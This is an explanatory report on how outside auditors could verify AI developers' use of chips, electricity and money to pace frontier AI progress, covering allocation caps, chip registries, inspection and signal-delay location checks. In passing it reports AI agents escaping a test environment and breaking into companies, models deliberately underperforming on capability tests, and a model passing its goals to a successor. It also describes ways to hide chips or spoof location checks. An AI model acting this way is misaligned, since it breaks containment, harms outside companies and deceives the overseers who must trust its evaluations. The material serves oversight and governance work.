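# Auditing compute, energy and capital to verify how fast AI developers are moving

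## What an audit of resources is meant to show

An audit of resources is an outside check on the computer chips an artificial intelligence (AI) company uses to build and run its systems, how long those chips run, and how much electricity and money the company uses. Researchers have proposed such audits to learn whether a company is holding back the growth of its AI's abilities or pushing it as fast as it can. The proposals concern frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The auditor could be a private firm working within one country or an international body that lets rival governments check on each other. Engineers have not yet built or stress-tested much of the technology that the more ambitious proposals need.

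### Training, inference and the units of computing

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. Training changes those values by passing data through the network many times. Inference runs the finished network to produce outputs, such as answers to customers' questions. Both use compute, the processing that AI chips do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. The compute needed for training depends on the size and design of the network, the volume of data and how often the developer reuses it. Answering one question takes far less compute, but a developer can run many copies of a model at once for months.

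Engineers measure compute in operations or in chip time. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. As an example of a law that uses this unit, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) working for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 GPU-hours. Newer chips do more work per hour than older ones, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, published median estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had access to about 1.74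 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The margins are wide, with a 90 percent interval for DeepMind of 1 million to 2.5 million.

### Caution and acceleration as patterns of use

A developer divides its chips among several jobs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sort these jobs by their effect on progress. External inference serves customers. Capabilities R&D is everything that makes AI more capable: experiments on algorithms and data, the production and filtering of training data, the training of stronger models, and the internal inference that supports this work, such as running the company's own coding agents. They separately count research with little effect on capabilities, classifiers that monitor for misuse, and idle chips that are spares or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimated that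 most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to the large training runs that produce new products.

An accelerating strategy, in these terms, is a policy of putting as many resources as possible into capabilities R&D, including AI that does AI research. A cautious strategy limits those resources, or lets capabilities advance only when the developer has met stated safety conditions. The aim of the caution is often pacing, which Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines as intervening to delay the time at which AI of a given capability level appears. Larsen and Dean offer a pair of made-up allocations that show how far apart the two patterns could lie:

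| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D, including customer traffic that feeds training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

An auditor must infer a developer's strategy from chips, logs, meter readings and invoices, and different strategies can produce the same figures. For example, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Over the same year, its fleet grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million, so half of the later fleet is more than twice the entire earlier fleet. A rush of new customers would explain R&D's falling share at least as well as caution would.

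A cautious policy can also go for long periods without affecting how a company uses its resources. Lifland separates unconditional pacing, such as a fixed 10 percent cap on compute for AI R&D, from conditional pacing, which takes effect only when a risk assessment or a capability threshold calls for it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, favours a conditional version. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds beyond which companies would have an incentive to move resources elsewhere. IFP prefers to wait because slower progress also has drawbacks, for instance for economic growth and new medicines. Before a company reaches such a threshold, its use of resources may look the same as that of a rival that never intends to slow down, so an auditor needs to know the company's rule as well as its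 records.

### Why promises are not enough

Suppose that two developers would each rather slow down together than race. Each still has reason to fear slowing down alone, because it would lose ground to its rival while the world still faced the risks of the rival's systems. If neither can see what the other does, racing is the safer choice for both, and both end up with the outcome they like less. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem among AI companies, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds it between states. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sees the same problem in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public. He reads it to mean that the company will not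 slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its research. Reliable checks would remove the fear of slowing down alone, but not the temptation to cheat. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so an audit helps only if a cheat would lose more from being caught than it gains from cheating, either through a penalty or because its rival returns to full speed.

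### Why the proposals start from inputs

Baker and colleagues give several reasons why testing a company's products is not enough for an outsider to judge its speed. Testers cannot learn from public products about the systems that a company runs only for itself, and the fastest progress might happen in its own research. A dishonest company might recognise the tester's questions and adjust the answers. Testers can also learn little from a product about how the company trained it.

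The remaining option is to audit the inputs to AI development. These are usually listed as data, algorithms, compute and the people who put them together. Baker and colleagues add electricity and water, and compare all six on two properties. The first is how specific the resource is to large-scale AI, since an auditor of a resource with many uses must examine a lot of unrelated business. The second is physical footprint, since a less visible resource requires a more thorough search.

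| Resource | Specialised for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Only chips are both specialised to AI and relatively hard to hide. Algorithms are just as specialised, but they take up almost no space and can be copied without removing the original. Staff are hard to audit because technical employees do not spend all their time on AI and many other people can acquire the same expertise. Electricity comes closest to chips, because a large AI data centre draws an unusual amount of power for its size and often has its own substation, though an operator could spread its chips over many sites to look less conspicuous.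 Sastry and colleagues point to further advantages of chips. A supplier can refuse to hand over a physical object, which is much harder with data or code; outsiders can measure computing power; and a small number of firms dominate several steps of chip production, so an auditor can start counting with those firms.

In the compute audit that Baker and colleagues describe, the operator of the chips declares what computing resources it has and how it used them. The verifier independently checks that the declared work took place and followed the rules. It must also rule out undeclared compute, which could be unreported work on known chips or entire unreported clusters. Even a strong check on the declared work achieves little if the operator can hide a second data centre.

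Compute is a proxy for progress, and sometimes a poor one. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as others already had. An audit of chips at the time would have shown nothing unusual. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and they expect any given violation to become easier as chips and algorithms improve. They also say that whether a rule written in FLOP achieves what policymakers want is a separate, unsolved problem.

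### What chips, electricity and money each reveal

A count of a company's chips shows its capacity, the most computing it could do, and records of the jobs run on those chips show how it used that capacity. The count has to record who uses the chips as well as who owns them, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It also has to include companies other than the frontier developers. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and others used most of that capacity.

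Electricity use helps show how much the chips ran. A busy chip draws more power than an idle one, so an auditor can use meter readings to check a company's claim that it left half its chips unused. But power alone understates growth in computing, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI, the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity in units of power over several years, reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its power capacity grew between nine and ten times in those two years, while Epoch AI puts the growth in H100-equivalents at about 17 times.

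Financial records give the earliest evidence of future computing capacity. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total. It also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments for future capacity. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance, so a contract signed today is evidence about computing a year or more away.

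Spending records do not show what a developer plans to do with its compute. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between research and customers. It also reports more customer demand than it can meet. An order for a million chips would fit a plan to race or a plan to sell more of its existing products equally well.

### From monitoring training runs to disclosing all compute

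The first detailed proposals concerned single, very large training runs. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring compute to check whether developers followed rules on such runs, and Baker and colleagues built on his analysis of which rules an outsider could enforce this way. In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues widened the subject from training runs to compute as a general instrument of policy. They listed many options, including mandatory reports of training compute, an international register of chips, and measures to change the overall pace of AI progress. They did not endorse the list as a whole, and they disagreed among themselves about which options were desirable.

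In 2025 attention turned to how rivals could check each other in practice. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025), a brief published in June, listed the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could already verify or would soon be able to. In July, Baker and colleagues published a working paper, based partly on 18 expert interviews, that described six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features inside chips to protected whistleblowers. They judged that the methods relying on people could start with little preparation, but that those relying on hardware would probably remain open to evasion until engineers had made substantial progress.

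On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported. A week after the disclosure, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development should that ever become necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it, and by August 2 Willison (2026) gave the number of signatories as 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter argues that no company or country can slow down alone, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated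 research* points out that it does not call for a stop or a pause. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI endorsed the aim of developing the means to slow down.

The letter left open what the tools should be. In November 2026 Lifland, and then Larsen and Dean, proposed verified compute allocation disclosures. A company would regularly report how it divides its compute, and an independent auditor would check the reports. All three were writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Their proposals cover all of a company's computing, including experiments and customer service, whereas Shavit had looked at training runs. Larsen and Dean published in some haste and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

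Companies have so far agreed to less than an audit of resources. Six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, met US officials on December 3, 2026 to set dates for carrying out an AI accord they had signed with the Trump administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones, which include hiring an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of the companies' models. The list includes no audit of compute, electricity or spending.

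## Rules that turn caution into a measurable quantity

An auditor can judge whether a company's use of compute is cautious only by comparing it with a limit set beforehand. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has the fullest list of candidate limits, though the group wrote it in about a week after the employees' open letter and describes it as tentative. Each limit applies to how a company divides its compute, the size of a training run, the age of the AI models that help with research, or the risk that outside assessors estimate.

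### The candidate limits

A ceiling on training compute limits the number of operations a developer may use to train one model. The auditor has to measure the large training runs and, as Lifland notes, establish that no data centre hosts an unreported one. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, recommends such a ceiling only as a backstop. The proposal's main limit is a hard cap on all the compute a company uses for internal R&D, with a progressive tax below the cap. The cap is for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as catastrophic misuse, and the tax is for those that grow gradually as AI improves.

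A cap can also be a share, such as Lifland's 10 percent of compute for AI R&D or the 15 percent that Larsen and Dean use. Lifland writes that he and his colleagues prefer this to other ways of restricting the inputs to AI research. To check a share, an auditor needs to know the company's total compute as well as the part that goes to capabilities R&D. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities R&D, even if it also makes AI safer.

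The AI Futures Project's list includes two floors instead of a cap. A company would use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results it publishes. Because the research is published, the auditor doesn't have to decide whether it is really about safety. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would be paying for research that its competitors could use. But researchers may leave the company's best methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant. The Project would therefore start the research floor at about 5 percent, allow some redactions, and raise the floor once the arrangement works.

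For the customer floor to work, the company must also not train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise, a friendly customer could do part of the company's research for it. A floor of 100 percent would amount to a pause, since no compute would remain for training. Even then, engineers could keep making inference cheaper, and a company could stockpile training data before the rule took effect.

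Another option restricts which models may help with AI research. Under the Project's version, a company could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The auditor would have to identify which AI activity counts as AI research and which model did it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a shorter wait in an essay on November 30, 2026. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants 60 to 90 days to pass before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Under his proposal, safety work would be exempt and regulators could extend the period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

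The last candidate is a limit on risk itself, which is the Project's best guess at the ideal rule, though it would need more preparation and might be hard to carry out well. The Project suggests that a company should incur less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the risk, and the regulator would take a weighted average. The 1 percent comes from an example in which AI, developed at full speed, would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover on the way. If regulation lowered that chance to 40 percent, and three companies shared it equally over 18 months, each would incur about 0.9 percent a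 month. Stretching the period to 30 months would lower the figure to about 0.6 percent. The Project concedes that its limit is enormously high by the standards of aviation, where US rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

| Limit | Suggested threshold | What the auditor must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for one training run | A fixed number of FLOP | The size of each large run, and that no others exist |
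| Share for capabilities R&D | At most 10% or 15% | Total compute, and which jobs advance capabilities |
| Share for outside customers | At least 70%, or 100% in a pause | That the customers are real and their data does not feed training |
| Share for published safety research | At least 25%, starting near 5% | That the code and results are public |
| Age of models used in AI research | At least nine months | Which model did which research |
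| Assessed existential risk | Below 1% a month | That the assessors are competent and independent |

Amodei would rather avoid compute caps. Diario TI reports that he wants regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he gives no values for the thresholds. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become.

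### The share rules as inequalities

Write a company's allocation as a vector (c, e, s, m, d). Here c is the share of compute for capabilities R&D, including customer traffic that feeds training, and e is the share for other service to customers. Research with little effect on capabilities takes s, classifiers that watch for misuse take m, and d is idle. No share is negative, and together they add up to 1. The proposed rules are then:

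- R&D cap: c ≤ 0.10, or c ≤ 0.15
- Floors: e ≥ 0.70 and s ≥ 0.25, where s counts only published safety research

The floors together imply that c + m + d ≤ 0.05, so they are much stricter than either cap.

In this notation, Larsen and Dean's made-up company moves from (0.66, 0.19, 0.04, 0.04, 0.07) to (0.20, 0.51, 0.11, 0.11, 0.07). Even the second allocation breaks all of these rules. To meet the 15 percent cap, the company would have to move another five points out of capabilities R&D to any other use. To meet the floors of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, it would have to add 19 points to the first and 14 to the second. It can't meet both floors while 7 percent of its chips are idle, because the total would be 102 percent.

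A regulator could solve this by leaving idle chips out of the total. The floors would then take about 88 of the 93 points in use, leaving fewer than five for capabilities R&D and the misuse classifiers combined. Since the classifiers already take 11 points, the company would have to cut these safeguards to comply, unless the rule counted them as part of serving customers. A company could pass or fail the same audit depending on how the rule counts idle chips and classifiers.

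A share also doesn't measure the size of the fleet. A company whose fleet grew about 4.5-fold in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, could cut the share it uses for capabilities R&D from 66 to 15 percent and still devote as much compute to it as before.

### Fixed limits and triggered limits

The 10 and 15 percent caps are unconditional. A conditional limit applies only after a finding about capabilities or risk, so it could slow one company while leaving another alone in the same week. Lifland also describes a "quasi-conditional" form, in which someone adjusts the limit in response to events without having written down the criteria beforehand. The Project's floors fit that description, since the government would adjust them based on the capabilities it tracks, for instance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

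A trigger gives the auditor a second thing to check and the company a reason to influence the finding, which it could do by training its models to do badly on tests of AI research. The Project expects auditors to be able to detect this by giving the models extra training on such tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of the deception.

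The trigger is weakest when the company controls it. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and Mynavi News reports that it will wait longer if it judges its security and safety work inadequate by then. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The article accepts that the company did postpone something, because its share prospectus also mentioned the delay and a false statement there carries legal risk.

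Fixed compute limits are easier to apply fairly than risk limits. The Project notes that they bind every frontier company equally, and that outsiders can more easily catch a government that ignores a breach than one that pressures a risk assessor. Risk limits are more open to such pressure, but they give companies better incentives. If a company caught its model trying to pass on its own goals to the model's successor, withdrawing the model would lower the company's assessed risk. Under a compute cap, the company could keep using the model and still comply.

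### How much delay the models predict

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable arrangement. The AI Futures Project has modelled its floors starting from when AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The floors leave 5 percent of compute for capabilities R&D, and the Project assumes that published safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent would.

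Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, provides a simpler model that a reader can check by hand. It starts at the same point and ends when AI outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months. A single lab divides it into shares for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), so that x + s + i = 1, and full speed means 50, 5 and 45 percent. The pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, multiplied by a factor that rises tenfold as the AI doing the research improves. If the lab holds its research share at x throughout, the time T in months until it finishes satisfies

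2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 / √(x/0.5).

Gan works out the case of 25 percent. The other rows follow from the same formula:

| Share for capability research | Months to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | none |
| 25% | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| 15% | 25.4 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 28.2 | 10.2 |
| 5% | 33.1 | 15.1 |

The 7.4-month delay from a 15 percent cap is shorter than Larsen and Dean's one-year delay, but their cap might begin well before AI automates software engineering. Their example also starts from a higher research share. If full speed meant a 66 percent research share, the delay in Gan's model would be 9.3 months. Fleet growth makes a larger difference. With a fixed number of chips, a cut from 50 to 15 percent would cause a 14.9-month delay. Models of this kind may understate the delay. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* assumes that a company with a tenth of its compute never has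 to restart training from scratch, and concludes that a real cut would probably slow the company somewhat more.

Growth also explains why a constant share slows early progress more than late progress. With a 15 percent share, Gan's lab advances at 55 percent of the full-speed pace at the first level of capability. At the last level it advances at 84 percent, because it arrives there later, when it has more chips. The AI Futures Project finds the same pattern in its own model and considers it a serious flaw, because extra time is most valuable near the end, when haste is most dangerous and AI could do much of the safety research. To hold research compute constant in Gan's scenario, a regulator would have to halve the permitted share every six months. The nine-month rule suits the later stages better than the floors do, because a nine-month-old model is further behind the newest one when progress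 is fast. The Project concedes that slowing down early could help if rivals can easily steal or copy models, because developers would spend longer at levels where there is less to steal.

Gan mainly asks who should give up compute for more safety research. In the model, safety research builds knowledge that lowers all later risk. A regulator minimises the chance that humans lose control of AI, within two limits. It may take at most 11.5 percent of the value that customers would receive during the 18 months, and it may delay any level of capability by at most 12 months. Full speed carries a 75 percent risk, a figure Gan takes from the Project's worked example.

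In the baseline case, the extra compute for safety research should come from customers. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, safety research rises from 5 to 14.8 percent, and customers fall to 35.2 percent. The risk drops to 57.7 percent, or to about 51 percent if the lab does more of the safety research early. An auditor applying a 15 percent research cap or a 70 percent customer floor would fail this allocation. It does best because Gan assumes that customers can use all the compute that research no longer needs once the lab has finished, so each month of delay keeps a lot of compute from them.

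The result fails, and capability research becomes the cheaper source, if customers can use less than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after that research finishes, or if the research takes more than 64 percent at the start. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that share includes free users and some safety work. Gan also assumes that a regulator can observe and enforce the allocation, which an audit would have to make possible. A fixed rule is a much worse choice if safety research also advances capabilities. Gan presents the risk figures as consequences of the assumed judgements, not as estimates of the actual danger.

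### Progress that builds up behind a limit

If a regulator delays only large training runs, researchers can keep finding better algorithms and preparing better data. Lifland calls the resulting stock of unused improvements a software overhang. It could produce a sudden jump in capabilities when the regulator approves the next run, and rivals could steal it in the meantime. Lifland therefore wants limits that also slow research experiments. Anthropic's current delay could create a small overhang because its smaller internal research continues, and UA.News reports that Amodei expects this research to make up for part of the lost time.

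How much progress would catch up after a pause in the growth of training runs is open to dispute. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that impressive new systems attract more researchers to the field, so a pause would slow later progress too. It also presents the opposite argument, that scarce compute would push developers towards efficiency gains they now neglect, some of which would work at larger scale once compute became available again.

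Rising efficiency also weakens a fixed ceiling on training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress makes a given amount of compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. At that rate, after two years a run just under the ceiling could do what previously took about 12 times as much compute. To keep capabilities from rising, a regulator would have to divide the ceiling by 3.5 every year, and would soon have to detect much smaller runs by many more developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes how efficiency gains let more developers reach a given level of performance, while those with the most compute reach new capabilities first.

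A cap on all R&D compute avoids part of this problem, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which use compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a theory in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Experimental support for the theory is limited and comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

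Limits on software research can still let chips accumulate that would speed up research once the limits end. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. The two countries would pause software progress while building up huge amounts of compute, which would greatly speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal failed. Rules that limit research's share of compute carry a similar danger, since a company could move chips from customers back to research as soon as the rule lapsed. For an international deal, the Project proposes a mechanism to destroy compute if the deal breaks down, but it considers this mechanism less important within one country.

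### Losing the lead to unregulated rivals

A limit that binds only American companies could let Chinese ones overtake them. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason, although he wants the industry to go more slowly. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead leaves more room to slow down than Amodei believes. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party.

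ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), and they buy data and adopt techniques after others have paid to develop them. If American companies slow down, their followers have less to copy. Each further step in capability also takes several times more compute, so a company that gives up a large part of its compute falls back less than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would take away a good part of American companies' lead but probably not all of it.

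The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely, and accepts that a slowdown in one country can gain at most about a year. It adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services. A company that raced ahead might have its best model stolen soon after building it, so improving security first could leave it with a larger lead. But better security also weakens part of the case for slowing down alone. If Chinese companies could no longer copy American models, the United States would start with a larger lead, but an American slowdown would do less to hold China back.

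### Whether to set a limit now

The Institute for Progress is less sure that companies should slow down at all. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan find the evidence unclear on how much automated research will speed up AI. Shortages of compute or diminishing returns could keep capabilities growing at about the current rate. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. They want any policy to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. They also want it to do little harm if the risks prove small, and to avoid putting cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

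A 15 percent cap from a fixed date does badly on the first test, because it covers all capabilities R&D, harmless or not. A customer floor does better on the second, since it moves compute towards people who use existing AI. The nine-month rule is the AI Futures Project's best answer to the sceptics, because if AI research does not speed up much, old models will be nearly as useful as new ones and the rule will have little downside.

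The Project also sees a danger in waiting for a threshold. By the time everyone agrees that AI has reached it, AI may have passed more dangerous thresholds, or the government may have changed its mind. The Project's members disagree about whether strict limits today would do much good, but they all support a moderate trial now, preferably a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent, so that companies and auditors can practise.

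## Counting the chips and finding undeclared ones

The auditor has to find out how many chips exist before checking how anyone uses them, because a limit on use means little if a developer has a second, undeclared fleet.

### The chip balance

The method is an inventory balance, like a shopkeeper's yearly stocktake. Nuclear inspectors use one to check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium. For chips, it reads:

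opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported, retired or destroyed = expected stock

The auditor then counts the chips and compares the two totals. Here is a made-up example for a country with a large AI industry:

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 |
| Made or imported | + 400,000 |
| Exported | − 60,000 |
| Retired or destroyed | − 40,000 |
| Expected stock | 1,300,000 |
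| Stock counted | 1,261,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 39,000 |

Although the gap is only 3 percent, the 39,000 missing chips could do nearly 50 times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, each chip would do about 1.26 × 10²² operations in a year, and all 39,000 would do about 4.9 × 10²⁶.

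Honest bookkeeping errors could explain most of a gap this size. Suppose the import records could be wrong by 5 percent (20,000 chips) and the final count by 2 percent (about 25,000). If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(20,000² + 25,000²), or about 32,000 chips. The gap therefore doesn't prove that anyone cheated, but a cheat could divert 30,000 chips and attribute the gap to bookkeeping errors.

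The balance also can't reveal chips left out of the opening stock. If a country never declared a data centre, the chips in it are missing from both the expected stock and the count, so the two totals still match.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many chips could go undeclared. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers only 15 percent of them, although Epoch was looking only for large sites.

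Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They conclude that most proposals focus on the first. If a register included every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began.

### Factories, sales records and registers

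New chips are the easiest entry to check because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) puts the number of plants making chips below the 14-nanometre generation at fewer than two dozen in 2023. An auditor would need access to these plants and their sales records, and therefore the consent of a few companies and their governments. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now. However, China is investing heavily in its own production, which inspectors in Taiwan cannot count.

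The records become less reliable after the first sale. Liberal.gr's *Μπορεί η «επαλήθευση τοποθεσίας» να σταματήσει το λαθρεμπόριο στα τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης;* describes how smugglers use shell companies to buy chips in countries without restrictions and then move them to China. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Customs statistics can point to the countries smugglers route chips through, but they can't be used to trace particular chips.

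A chip registry would give each chip an identity and record its movements from factory to destruction. Ansari rates this as a near-term project that needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The registry would become inaccurate if chips moved without an update, as could happen in Malaysia. On November 12, 2026, the country's trade minister said that a new law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He acknowledged that some parties had already rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). A register that recorded only imports would still list those chips in Malaysia. The minister did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors.

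The minister later said that the rules would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Chinese-made chips would presumably go uncounted. An analyst told the newspaper that colocation operators, who rent out space and power to customers with their own machines, may know little about who uses the chips. The government expects to put the bill to parliament in 2027.

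### Inspectors, seals and cameras

Physical inspection is the oldest and most developed method. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it could begin immediately if governments agreed. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Serial numbers would stop an operator from showing the same chips at two sites.

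Inspectors can check a random sample of serial numbers instead of reading every one. If 3 percent of the chips on a site's list are missing, a random check of 100 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If only one in a thousand is missing, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Sampling tests only the list, so it cannot find chips in a building that the operator never mentioned.

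Between visits the auditor relies on cameras and seals. A seal shows that someone has opened a rack, though it can't stop them. Ansari argues for the same standard inside the chips, where protections should reveal tampering even if they can't prevent it. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on any one chip, but it would struggle to do so thousands of times, and inspectors could look for evidence of tampering. The main practical drawback of inspection is the labour. Ansari notes that visits cannot provide continuous monitoring, so a fleet spread over many sites would need either a large staff or long gaps between visits.

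### Locating chips by signal delay

A location check could confirm remotely that a chip is at its registered location. Servers at known places, called landmarks, each send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after t seconds comes from at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply within 2 milliseconds, whatever sent it is at most 300 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Network delays only increase this maximum distance, so an operator can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Satellite navigation would be a poorer choice because its signals are easier to fake and often cannot penetrate data centre walls.

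The method requires the chip to have an internet connection and a key that stays secret. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the key could respond from a device in Singapore while the chip runs somewhere else. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years, but says that strong protection against tampering still needs research. A chip's failure to ever respond is a warning sign only if the chip is listed in a register, and a genuine response doesn't show who is using the chip.

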